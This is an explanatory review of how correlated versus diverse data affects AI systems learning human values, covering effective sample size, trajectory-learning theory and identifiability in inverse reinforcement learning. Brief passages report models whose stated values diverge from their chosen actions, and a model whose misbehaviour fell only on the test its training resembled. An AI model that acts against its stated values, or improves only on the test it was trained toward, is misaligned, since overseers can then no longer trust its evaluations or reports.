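# Do Many Correlated Observations Substitute for Diverse Examples When Learning Human Values?

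## The question and the ideas it depends on

A machine learning system learns from examples, while an ordinary computer program follows rules that somebody wrote. Good rules for kindness or fairness are hard to write, so researchers who want AI systems to respect human values rely heavily on examples, such as recordings of people acting, judgements about a system's output, and long conversations. How much a system can learn from this data is hard to judge from the amount alone, because a very large dataset may come from very few sources.

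A learner could study kindness from a video of one family's dinner or from photographs of many families' dinners. A camera recording one family at thirty frames a second captures 10,000 frames in about five and a half minutes. In that time, a father might cut up a child's meat and an older sister might give away the last potato. The learner can follow each act from start to finish: the child struggles with the knife, the father notices, the child eats. But it sees only one set of faces and one family's customs about who serves whom. With 100 photographs, each of a different family, the learner can't see what happened a minute earlier, so a hand on a shoulder could be comfort or restraint. However, some of these families eat from a shared dish and some from separate plates, so the learner has a chance to work out that plates have nothing to do with kindness.

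*The Dollar Street Dataset*, by Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, is close to the second collection. It contains 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries, with labels such as "plate of food" and "place where eating dinner". The labels name household items rather than values, but the photographs show how much one word can cover. A stove in Burundi looks little like a stove in Denmark. IEEE Spectrum reported that image-recognition systems trained on easily available photographs correctly identified household items from lower-income countries as little as 20 percent of the time. A concept of kindness learned from similarly narrow examples would probably transfer no better.

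The frames of the dinner are *correlated observations*: they share a source, so knowing one helps predict the next. Photographs of families picked separately are *independent examples*, where one gives no information about which other will turn up. Whatever a group of observations has in common, such as a room, a video or a person, is their *setting*. The question is when a pile of correlated observations from one setting, or a few, teaches as much about values as a smaller number of examples from many settings. (Statisticians have a measure for part of this, the *effective sample size*: the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise estimate.)

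### Three forms of correlated data

Video frames filmed close together usually show the same place, light and people. In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) cut a filmed walk through Venice into short clips, each starting a sixtieth of a second after the one before, so neighbouring clips were nearly identical. Most systems learn through a long series of small corrections, each computed from a small batch of examples, and Han and colleagues compared the direction of each correction with that of the next. The two directions were almost unrelated when the clips were shuffled, but often almost the same when the clips were in their original order, so a new batch mostly repeated the previous correction. In *I Have a Stream* (2026), a window of B frames moves forward s frames at each step, so consecutive batches share B − s frames whenever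 s is smaller than B, and s is typically much smaller.

Repeated demonstrations are correlated in another way. Each demonstration is a *trajectory*, one continuous sequence of observations or actions. If someone shows a robot how to pour water a hundred times in one kitchen, the bottle may start in a different spot each time, but the kitchen stays the same, and usually so do the bottle and the demonstrator's habits. Shuffling doesn't remove this correlation, because the hundredth demonstration resembles the first about as much as the second does.

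The observations in one long interaction, such as months of conversation with a single user, are correlated because they all come from the same person. Each remark also responds to earlier ones, including the system's own, so the learner partly produces the data it learns from. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, notes that values vary within individuals as well as between them. *Data for IRL*, a forum post that summarises a research project on learning values from behaviour, attributes much of the variation within individuals to context, and contrasts Facebook with the dinner table. Ten hours of talk about someone's job may reveal little about how they treat their children. Long interactions are still useful because people make long plans, and a short excerpt may end before the goal becomes clear.

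It therefore matters why observations resemble one another. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025), a philosophical paper on evidence, describes two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. If both heard the same radio forecast, the second prediction adds little evidence. Two doctors who agree on a diagnosis may have used the same test results, trained at similar schools or talked to each other, and each possibility weakens the evidence from their agreement by a different amount. Repetition can even be more useful than variety. When nobody knows whether an instrument is reliable, several matching readings from it are evidence that it does more than produce noise, and this can outweigh the benefit of a second instrument. Similarly, watching one person for a long time might help a learner distinguish that person's habits from their occasional mistakes.

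### What "learning values" can mean

A system may learn to *recognise* a value-relevant concept, so that it can pick out the kind act from a list. Current language models do this well. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each of the four options expressed a different value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes benevolence, security and power. When told to choose the action that best fitted a named value, four models averaged 88.7% correct. Human experts scored 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions.

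*Inferring what a person wants* is a separate ability. A system could recognize generosity perfectly and still fail to predict whether a particular guest would like a second helping, because that depends on facts about the guest, and photographs of other people's dinners contain few of those facts.

*Being disposed to act well* concerns what the system does when nobody has asked it to identify anything. The evidence here is less encouraging. Huang and colleagues also gave ten models a standard questionnaire about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed by the models' choices in the Reddit scenarios. The correlation was only 0.32, but it was also modest for human participants, at 0.41. Choosing between given options is also different from acting. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) came a little closer to testing action by comparing the values that models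 stated with the dialogue they then wrote, across 4,941 scenarios. The two often failed to match, even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

Training can also produce one of these achievements without the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its tests. Misbehaviour fell on that test but not on separate measures that the training had not targeted.

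So the answer about correlated data may depend on what is being learned. The 100 photographs look more useful for recognising kindness across the world, but the 10,000 frames are clearly better for working out what the youngest child at that one table wants, even though they are correlated. It is hard to say in advance which would be better for learning dispositions, because the worry is about situations that neither collection contains.

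### How systems learn from such data

The simplest method is *imitation learning*, which trains a system to copy recorded demonstrations. The system predicts what the father did from what he saw, and it may learn to cut up meat without representing why he did it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to explain why people act as they do. From their behaviour, it infers a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes and serves as a formal stand-in for what someone wants. If the father lets his own food go cold while he cuts, a high score for "the child eats" would explain it, but so would a high score for "the child stops complaining".

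A third approach is to ask people directly. In a *preference comparison*, a person judges which of two responses, or two pieces of behaviour, is better. Developers collect many of these judgements and train a network, the *reward model*, to predict which output people would prefer. They can then train another system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Developers usually build these systems from a *pretrained model*, which has already learned from broad data such as a large part of the web. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international report of that name, much recent progress comes from work after the initial training.

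Pretraining makes it harder to judge how useful correlated data is. A model that has already seen thousands of dinners may need the frames of this one only to pick out something it can already represent. Pretraining had a large effect in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), where a robot learned to pour water from demonstrations in 32 places. The robot scored 0.90 out of 1 when the visual part of its network was pretrained and then fine-tuned, and 0.03 when that part was trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. The experiment measured skill, not values, but it shows that a dataset's usefulness depends on the model being trained.

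### Independence is not diversity

*Diversity* is how much of the range of relevant situations a dataset covers. It is distinct from low correlation, since a dataset can be correlated but varied, or independent but narrow. The examples of the dinner and the 100 families can obscure this distinction because the first is correlated and narrow, while the second is independent and varied.

| | Narrow coverage | Wide coverage |
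|---|---|---|
| **Separate random draws** | 100 families picked at random from one wealthy suburb | 100 families picked at random from the whole world |
| **One continuous recording** | 10,000 frames of one dinner | A two-hour walk through a city |

Each draw from the suburb is independent of the last, but no number of further draws will turn up a family that cooks over an open fire. Large web collections have a milder version of this problem because a disproportionate share of their pictures comes from Europe and North America.

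The walk is the reverse case, because each frame is nearly the same as the next but the film as a whole can be varied. Venkataramanan, Rizve and colleagues (2023), in *Is ImageNet Worth 1 Video?*, gathered ten first-person videos, nine of them walks through cities. The videos average over an hour and a half, and each was filmed in one uninterrupted take. A walk may pass from a city centre to a market, a park and a waterfront, and in some videos daylight fades to dark. A walking video contained more distinct objects per frame than equally continuous kitchen footage of the same length.

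Whether examples are independent also depends on what one wants to learn about. Pictures drawn at random from one family's albums are independent examples of that family's life, but they are correlated as examples of family life in general because they all come from the same family. The Dollar Street photographs cover 63 countries, but they are also clustered, with an average of about 95 pictures per home.

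Wide coverage helps only if it extends to the feature that matters. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay from January 2026, describes a network trained on forks of every material, seen from every angle, but all with three to five tines. A fork with six tines would still fall outside the training data on the dimension that matters, the number of tines. *Problems with learning values from observation*, another forum post, gives an example closer to human values. In it, a brain chemical alone determines happiness, and people smile only when they have plenty of it. A learner that observes both the chemical and the smiles may wrongly conclude that smiling is part of what makes people happy. Observing one person who smiles while miserable might correct this mistake, but observing a thousand more people who smile in the same circumstances as before would not.

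Research on human learning supports the general preference for variety. For example, infants struggle to learn "dog" from Chihuahuas alone, according to *The role of variability* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics). But *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) concludes from studies across many domains that varied input tends to make learning harder at first and more general later. An experiment that stops early could therefore favour the narrow dataset.

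### What a fair test needs

Adding 99 families to a dataset normally adds data too, so either change could explain an improvement. A fair test holds the total amount of data fixed and varies the number of settings. *Visual Imitation Made Easy* (2020) has the simplest version of this design. With a quota of 100 demonstrations, one robot learned from many demonstrations of the same objects and scenes, and another from a few demonstrations of each of many scenes. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* worked on a larger scale, with up to 32 training places, and held the total fixed in some comparisons. To measure how well the robots coped with new places, the researchers tested them only in places absent from the training data.

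*Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023) addresses the narrower question of how the order of the data affects training. It compared training on a continuous stream with training on the same number of frames from random moments in the same collection of videos. Since both learners drew on the same collection, the comparison isolates the problems that correlated batches cause during training, but it cannot show whether the collection was varied enough.

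The last requirement, which is easy to get wrong, is to test the learner in settings it has not seen. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) used smartphone recordings of 30 people to train a program to recognize activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. When they split the recordings at random, so that the same people appeared in both training and test data, the error was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. When they tested the program on new people, the error was 27% after training on two people and fell to about 7% as the number of people in the training data grew.

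Saeb and colleagues explain the difference with an imagined example of diagnosing Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program that has already seen recordings of all four can get every diagnosis right by recognising the person, while learning almost nothing about the disease. Similarly, a value learner tested only on held-back frames of the same dinner could pass by recognising the father rather than the kindness.

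Which data count as unseen depends on whom the system will serve. A system meant for new users should be tested on people who are not in its training data. For a system meant for one user, Saeb and colleagues' reasoning suggests testing on later recordings of that person. If the system is learning values, the test should ideally also include new topics and conversations with different people. A stricter version, the *out-of-distribution test*, uses kinds of situations that the training data did not contain.

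Few studies meet all of these conditions, and those that do have mostly varied places and objects. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for robots that learn from human video. They work for a company that has built a dataset around diversity, so they have a stake in the answer, but they report that one group, with the total fixed at 200,000 clips, saw no consistent gain from more varied scenes, objects or interactions alone. They also found no controlled study of pretraining on first-person video that changed the number of people demonstrating while keeping the hours constant. This gap matters for learning values because people's values differ a good deal.

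## Statistical theory: how much a correlated observation is worth

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they recruit patients through clinics. Patients at one clinic share doctors and a neighbourhood, so the fiftieth patient from that clinic usually adds less information than the first from another. Statisticians have a formula for how much less, and it applies equally to frames from one film or remarks by one person.

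### Groups with something fixed in common

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people help each other at dinner. She picks k families at random, films each one, takes m frames from each film and gives every frame a score for helpfulness. Each score has three parts: the average across all families, the amount by which this family differs from that average, and the amount by which this frame differs from the family's usual level. Let b be the variance of the family part, which measures how widely families differ, and let w be the variance of the frame part. The correlation between two frames of the same family is then

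r = b / (b + w)

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variation that comes from differences between families. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the same ratio for trials that assign treatments to whole clinics.

Averaging all km scores shrinks the two kinds of variation by different amounts. There are km separate frame parts, so they contribute w/km to the variance of the average. But there are only k family parts, however many frames the researcher takes, so they contribute b/k. If V stands for the total variance b + w, the sum of the two contributions is

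V × (1 + (m − 1)r) / km

An average of N independent scores has variance V/N. The correlated data is therefore as good as N independent scores when

N = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

This N is the effective sample size, and statisticians call the denominator the design effect.

With 10 clips of 1,000 frames and r = 0.5, the formula gives 10,000/500.5, or about 20 independent examples. Ten frames per clip are worth about 18, so the remaining 9,900 frames add fewer than two. Filming an eleventh family for a few seconds would add about as much as those 9,900 frames. With r = 0.05, the same 10,000 frames are worth about 196 independent examples.

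As m grows, the effective size approaches k/r, which is 20 in the first case and 200 in the second. Filming the same ten families more cannot raise it above that limit. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case in which all members of a group are identical, so r is 1 and measuring a second member adds no information.

The value of r depends on what the researcher is measuring, so a dataset has no single effective size. In a film of one dinner, r might be close to 1 for who sits at the head of the table and close to 0 for whose hand is moving. The film could therefore provide almost no evidence about seating customs in general but quite good evidence about how people pass dishes.

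### Streams that keep moving

A film of a long walk through a city is different, because the street in view at the start is out of view ten minutes later. The standard model for such data is a *first-order autoregressive process*, in which each value's deviation from the average is r times the previous deviation plus a fresh random amount. The correlation is r between neighbouring frames and r^h between frames h steps apart. With r = 0.99, it falls to about 0.5 after 69 frames and to about 0.01 after 460.

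The effective size again comes from the variance of an average. For any steady sequence of n values, that variance is V/n multiplied by

1 + 2 × the sum, over every gap h from 1 to n − 1, of (1 − h/n) × c(h)

where c(h) is the correlation between values h steps apart. In a long autoregressive stream, the terms h/n hardly matter and the expression becomes 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + ...), which equals (1 + r)/(1 − r). So the effective size is

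n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

With n = 10,000 and r = 0.99, the effective size is about 50. Each effective example takes 199 frames, or between six and seven seconds of film at thirty frames a second. Filming for twice as long would double the effective size to about 100. Filming for the same time at sixty frames a second would produce 20,000 frames, but neighbouring frames would then have a correlation of about 0.995, so the effective size would still be about 50.

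### Ceilings and discounts

The two formulas behave very differently as the data grows.

| Data | 10,000 frames | 100,000 frames | 1,000,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clips, r = 0.5 within each clip | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten clips, r = 0.05 within each clip | 196 | 200 | 200 |
| One stream, r = 0.99 between neighbours | 50 | 503 | 5,025 |

The stream has by far the highest correlation between neighbouring frames, but it overtakes the second set of clips after about 40,000 frames. A feature that stays fixed throughout a source limits what a learner can get from that source, however long they watch. If the source keeps changing, correlation only reduces how much each frame teaches, and the learner can make up for this by watching for longer.

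The general expression above covers both cases. If c(h) equals r at every gap, the expression becomes 1 + (n − 1)r, the design effect for a single group. The ceiling exists because the correlation never fades as the gap grows, whether the correlation is high or low.

Most real recordings have both kinds of correlation. During a family dinner, the conversation changes while the family stays the same. Suppose differences between families account for only 5% of the variation in helpfulness, and the rest follows an autoregressive process with r = 0.99. Then 10,000 frames of one family are worth about 14 independent examples, 100,000 are worth about 19, and no number of frames is worth more than 20. A researcher who saw only the early gains could easily conclude, wrongly, that filming for longer would be enough.

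The ceiling applies only to questions about families in general. If the researcher wants to know about this one family, its difference from the average is part of the answer, so only the discount still applies.

### From averages to predictions

Both formulas apply to estimating an average. Most machine learning systems instead predict one thing from another, such as using a child's behavior to predict whether the father will help. Correlation between observations can be much less of a problem for this kind of prediction. Someone who measures how far a spring stretches under weights of one, two, three and four kilograms loses nothing by adding the weights in order, although each weight predicts the next. The measurements are useful because the weights differ and the errors are not all in the same direction.

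Theorists nevertheless used to analyse a long trajectory by treating it as a smaller number of independent examples. Sattar and Oymak (2020), in *Non-asymptotic and Accurate Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied a learner that sees one trajectory of a system and must infer the rule that produces each state from the last. They assumed that the system is stable, meaning that the effect of its starting state fades exponentially fast. If that effect becomes negligible after about L steps (roughly the *mixing time*), observations L steps apart are nearly independent, so a trajectory of T steps yields about T/L usable examples. The method gives no guarantee for a system in which the effect of the starting state never fades.

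Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, asked what happens when the learner sees many separate trajectories. Their learner performs linear regression: it predicts a number by multiplying each of d input features by a weight and adding up the results, and it has to estimate the weights from noisy examples. It receives N independent trajectories of T steps each. Once N is larger than d by some constant factor, the worst-case error is proportional to

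d / NT

This is the rate for NT independent examples. Correlation within each trajectory now affects it only by a constant factor, and the result doesn't require the influence of a trajectory's starting point to fade.

With fewer trajectories than features, the worst-case error is at least proportional to

d² / N²T

which is d/N times as large. Suppose there are 100 features and 10,000 observations. If the observations come from 100 trajectories of 100 steps, the learner does about as well as it would with independent examples. If they come from 10 trajectories of 1,000 steps, the error can be about ten times what independent examples would give, and with a single trajectory it can be about a hundred times. The source that produces these bad results is a random walk, which drifts without ever settling around an average.

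An extreme example in the paper shows why the number of trajectories matters. Each trajectory repeats one random input at every step, with a new random error in the label each time. A learner with 50 such trajectories and 100 features has 50 equations for 100 unknowns. Longer trajectories only repeat those equations, so the error stays large however long they are. With several hundred trajectories, the learner has enough equations, and repetition helps by letting it average out the errors in the labels. Exact copies of an input can therefore be worthless or almost as good as new examples, depending on how many different inputs the learner already has.

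The results of a small simulation by Tu and colleagues were consistent with this. They used 5 features and trajectories of 50 steps, varied the number of trajectories from 1 to 10, and ran 1,000 trials. They measured the ratio of the learner's error to that of a learner given independent inputs. With fewer than five trajectories, the ratio depended heavily on how unstable the system was. With ten trajectories, it was at most two for every system they tried.

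Several conditions have to hold. The true relationship must be linear in the features. Every combination of features must be unlikely to stay close to zero for a whole trajectory. The label errors must average zero at each step, whatever came before. The test trajectories must come from the same distribution as the training trajectories and be no longer than them. In the linear systems that Tu and colleagues analysed, testing on trajectories ten times as long as the training ones can multiply the worst-case error by ten.

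Linear regression with squared errors is a simple problem, and the proof relied on its special structure. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, extended the result to maximum likelihood, the general method of choosing whichever parameters make the observed data most probable. Earlier methods that applied this broadly either counted each trajectory as one example, giving an effective size of N, or divided NT by the mixing time. The new proof recovers the full NT, apart from logarithmic factors, in two steps:

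1. It treats each whole trajectory as a single example and bounds the *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the learned distribution over trajectories and the true one. The square of this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N.
2. Close to the truth, the squared distance is about a quarter of the squared error in the parameters, weighted by the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the data distinguishes one parameter value from its neighbours. If a trajectory keeps supplying new information, its Fisher information grows in proportion to T. A squared distance of about 1/N then implies a squared parameter error of about 1/NT.

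The conditions resemble those for linear regression. The true model must be among those the learner considers, the data must be sufficient to tell its parameters apart, each trajectory must keep supplying information, and there must be enough trajectories. For some harder problems, the required number of trajectories rises with their length, though Shekhtman and colleagues think this is a weakness of their proof.

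One of their examples resembles learning from people. A hidden coin toss at the start of each trajectory decides which of two random processes generates the whole trajectory. The two processes could be two types of person, one who repeats their previous choice 90% of the time and one who does so 40% of the time. A learner that watches one person for a year will measure one of these numbers very precisely and learn nothing about the other. If it watches many people, each for long enough to tell which type they are, its error in both numbers shrinks with the total number of observations, so long trajectories help.

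Shekhtman and colleagues assumed the learner knows that the two types are equally common. If it had to estimate how common each type was, each person would count as only one observation, however long the learner watched them. Long observation can thus reveal in detail how a kind of person behaves, but the learner needs to observe many people to find out which kinds exist and how common each one is. Shekhtman and colleagues give human dialogue as one example of a process that doesn't forget.

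### Two numerical checks

Bi and Calhoun (2025) tested the discount for streams in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, a study of the regular curves that describe how a model's error falls as its dataset grows. They generated artificial data from autoregressive processes with r set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and measured prediction error at a range of dataset sizes. At each size, the most correlated data produced the largest errors, but on logarithmic axes the three curves had similar slopes. When they replaced the number of observations with n(1 − r)/(1 + r), the curves fell on top of one another, which showed that correlation had slowed learning by a constant factor without changing the shape of the curve.

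The test was mild, since even r = 0.8 means only a ninefold discount, compared with 199-fold for the stream in the table. The experiment also could not have shown a ceiling, because the correlation in an autoregressive process always fades. Its result may not apply to prediction in general, since Tu and colleagues proved that the discount can disappear in linear regression when the label errors are independent.

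Bi and Calhoun say their analysis may not capture very long-lasting correlations, which they describe as common in natural data. With such correlations, the effective sample size has no ceiling, but it grows more slowly than the number of observations, n. For example, if the correlation between two observations is proportional to one over the square root of the gap between them, the effective sample size for estimating an average grows with the square root of n, so four times as much data is worth only twice as much.

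The second check directly compared using more trajectories with using longer ones. In *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods*, Hu, Martín de Diego and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recover a physical system's *Hamiltonian*, a formula for its total energy that determines its motion. Their main test system was a particle moving in two dimensions. They kept the total at 400 observations and divided it in five ways: 400 trajectories with one observation each, 200 with two, 100 with four, 50 with eight and 25 with sixteen. They repeated the comparison with observations spaced 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 units of time apart.

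The program needs a numerical approximation to connect one observation with the next, and Hu and colleagues tried two. With the more accurate approximation, the error rose steadily as they replaced separate trajectories with longer ones. With the less accurate one, the error changed little, because the approximation's own error outweighed any effect of the choice of data. With the interval between observations fixed, more trajectories would only have brought the program closer to a slightly wrong formula. An experiment with a poor learner can therefore make diversity look unimportant.

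The result is good evidence that a fixed number of observations can be worth less when it comes from fewer trajectories, but the size of the effect depends on the set-up. The longest trajectories lasted 1.6 units of time, and a small oscillation of this system takes about 6.3, so each one covered only a short piece of the particle's path. Longer intervals might have made the extra observations more useful, but only up to a limit, because the particle's energy never changes and no single trajectory, however long, can visit states with a different energy. Hu and colleagues' error bound depends on the number of trajectories and not on their length. They attribute this to their proof, which does not use the structure within a trajectory, so the bound does not show that length is worthless.

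### Where value learning may break the assumptions

When the labels are human judgements, it is doubtful that each one has a fresh error. An annotator who regards reserved families as cold will make the same mistake about every reserved family. More labels from that annotator will average out slips of attention but won't correct that opinion. The formula for groups then applies again, with annotators as the groups, so raising the ceiling requires more annotators.

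The true model must be among the candidates, and the data must be able to identify it. These requirements are also much harder to meet for values than for springs. A concept such as kindness has no known list of features, so nobody can check whether there are more settings than dimensions. Some goals also produce identical behaviour in a given setting, so no amount of data from that setting can fully reveal the reward function.

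The theorems above also assume that trajectories are separate draws from a process the learner doesn't affect, which isn't true of long conversations. If an assistant infers early that a user likes blunt advice, its later replies may give the user few chances to show otherwise. Later turns could then add less and less information, even though the user's preferences are as varied as before.

The most serious problem is the assumption that training and test situations come from the same source. A hundred demonstrations in one kitchen may count as a hundred independent trajectories if the robot will work in that kitchen. If it will work in other people's kitchens, they are one group, and k in the first formula is 1. This would explain why robots' performance often plateaus as they get more demonstrations in the same place. The formula also assumes that the k families are drawn at random from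 the population of interest, so it does not account for the bias when they all come from one suburb.

A more general version of Tu and colleagues' bound allows the test inputs to differ from the training inputs, but the bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest ratio, across all combinations of features, of the variance in the test inputs to the variance in the training inputs. If some combination has a hundred times the variance in the test situations, the bound is a hundred times larger. If that combination didn't vary at all in training, there is no bound. If a learner has seen only families who eat from separate plates, dish sharing never varied in its training data, so there is no bound on its error about how shared dishes relate to kindness, and more dinners with separate plates would not provide one.

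Even this version assumes that one rule connects inputs to labels everywhere. A spring's stretch follows the same rule from one laboratory to the next. But whether it is kind to give a guest a second helping without asking may depend on the household. If so, the learner needs examples from other households to discover that there is more than one rule.

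## What behaviour in one setting cannot reveal about a goal

The formulas for effective sample size describe how precisely data can estimate a quantity. They don't help distinguish between two goals that would produce exactly the same behaviour.

### A tie that repetition cannot break

Suppose a commuter drives to work along a river road, which is both the shortest route and the prettiest. An observer starts with 50:50 odds on whether she wants to save time or wants the view. After each observation, he uses Bayes' rule to update the odds, multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of what he saw if she wants to save time, divided by its probability if she wants the view. She is equally likely to take the river road under either explanation, so the ratio is 1, and the odds are still 50:50 after 10,000 mornings.

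Then the river road closes for repairs, and she has to choose between a quick route past some warehouses and a slow one through a park. Suppose someone who wants to save time would choose the warehouses with probability 0.9, and someone who wants the view would choose them with probability 0.1. She drives past the warehouses. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds move to 90:10 in favour of her wanting to save time. The observer learns more about her goal from that one morning than from the previous 10,000.

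A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. The commuter's goal is not identifiable from ordinary mornings, whether or not the observations are correlated. An observer who watched 10,000 different commuters for one morning each would have independent examples, but he still wouldn't know whether commuters choose the river road for speed or for the view. He needs a morning when the fastest road is not the most scenic one.

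The tie has to be exact. If the wish to save time made the river road even 0.1% more probable than the wish for a view did, the likelihood ratio would be 1.001 each morning, and 10,000 independent mornings would produce odds of about 22,000 to 1. Enough data can settle a near-tie, but only if the observer's model of the commuter is accurate to within a fraction of a percent. No model of human behaviour is that accurate, and a slightly wrong one could make the observer just as confident in the wrong answer.

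The road closure helps the observer distinguish only between explanations they have already thought of. A commuter might also avoid the park because she dislikes cyclists, for example. If the road closes again the next day and she repeats her choice out of habit, the observer learns little more about her goal.

### How far one setting narrows the possibilities

Researchers usually represent a setting as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward function scores the states, and a *policy* specifies what to do in each. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

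Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. A reward function R makes the policy optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, Pₐ is the corresponding table for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from following the policy, starting from each state. The inequality means that, in every state, the observed action is at least as good as taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

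Longer observation helps the learner identify the policy. Once it knows the policy, it has all the inequalities that this setting can provide, and many reward functions usually satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change what the agent would do in any setting. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability* and compare it to choosing between dollars and cents. They use *experimental unidentifiability* for reward functions that have the same best behaviour in the observed setting but different best behaviour elsewhere, as the commuter's two possible goals do.

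An agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square, x, illustrates the harmful kind of ambiguity about goals. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward that the agent collects when y lies on a shortest path to x. The agent's behaviour in the original maze fits both explanations. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may show that it does care about y. A further rearrangement may show that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which would let the learner infer something about how the agent trades off the two rewards.

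### Choosing settings that separate the possibilities

Amin and Singh prove that a learner needs surprisingly few settings if it can design them freely. Their method has two stages:

1. The learner sorts the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair has the higher reward. The learner pairs up the winners in the next setting and continues until it has found the best state. It finds the worst state in the same way.
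2. In every other state, the learner offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. It adjusts the odds of the gamble, halving the remaining uncertainty each time, until it knows roughly where the agent would be indifferent.

The learner tests all the states at once, so the number of settings it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 states, it needs ten settings to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and about seven more to place every other state within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best.

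Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange the world this freely, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner saw the agent's complete policy in each maze, so watching any single maze for longer would have added nothing. They measured the error on the square the learner got most wrong. With one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many combinations of maze and method. After 25 mazes that the learner selected to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the error was 0.27. After 25 random mazes, it was 0.97 at best, a level the selected mazes had reached after 16, and it seemed to have stopped improving because new random mazes repeated what earlier ones had shown.

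A learner usually cannot choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this case. It assumes that a person has the same underlying reward function in every task, and that each task adds a known reward. When someone parks a car, for example, the task's reward covers getting into the space, while the underlying reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If that policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

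The learner keeps track of the remaining candidates for the underlying reward function, which form a region with d dimensions, one for each feature that the function weighs. It encloses this region in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and acts on the candidate at the centre. When it makes a mistake, the person's demonstration rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre. The learner then draws a new ellipsoid around what is left. With ten features, each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4%. The true reward function and a small region around it always survive, so the shrinking has to stop, and the total number of mistakes is at most

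2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks the learner faces. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force any method to make a number of mistakes proportional to d ln(1/ε).

This result shows when repetition is enough. If every task is the same, the learner can't identify the reward function, but it doesn't need to, because it can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake. A system that will only work in the setting where it learned can therefore learn well enough from highly correlated data. But the bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, not when it makes them, so a learner could complete a million similar tasks without a mistake and then fail at the first unfamiliar one. The method also relies on a person to notice each failure and show what the learner should have done.

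Changing the task does not always reveal what a person values. Amin and colleagues show that if some weighted sum of features is the same for every available action, the learner may never find out how much the person cares about that sum. Suppose the commuter's only options were a road that is both short and pretty and a road that is neither. An experimenter could pay her to take one or the other and find out how much she values speed and beauty together, but no payment would show how much she values each unless there were a third road.

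### What a second setting adds

So far we have assumed that the person being observed always chooses the best action. Their choices then show how they rank their options but not how strongly they prefer one to another. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume an agent that chooses better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Formally, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of its choices. How often it takes each action then shows how much better one action is than another.

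Even this extra information doesn't identify the reward function from one setting. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Cao and colleagues prove that every reward function consistent with the behaviour has the form

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the possible next states)

where v can assign any number at all to each state. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free, one for each state.

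The free number v(s) is the total value that the agent expects from state s onwards. The agent's behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that value comes from the action itself and how much from what it leads to. Someone who visits an elderly neighbour every Sunday may enjoy the visits or may be hoping for an inheritance, and watching the same visits for another year wouldn't show which.

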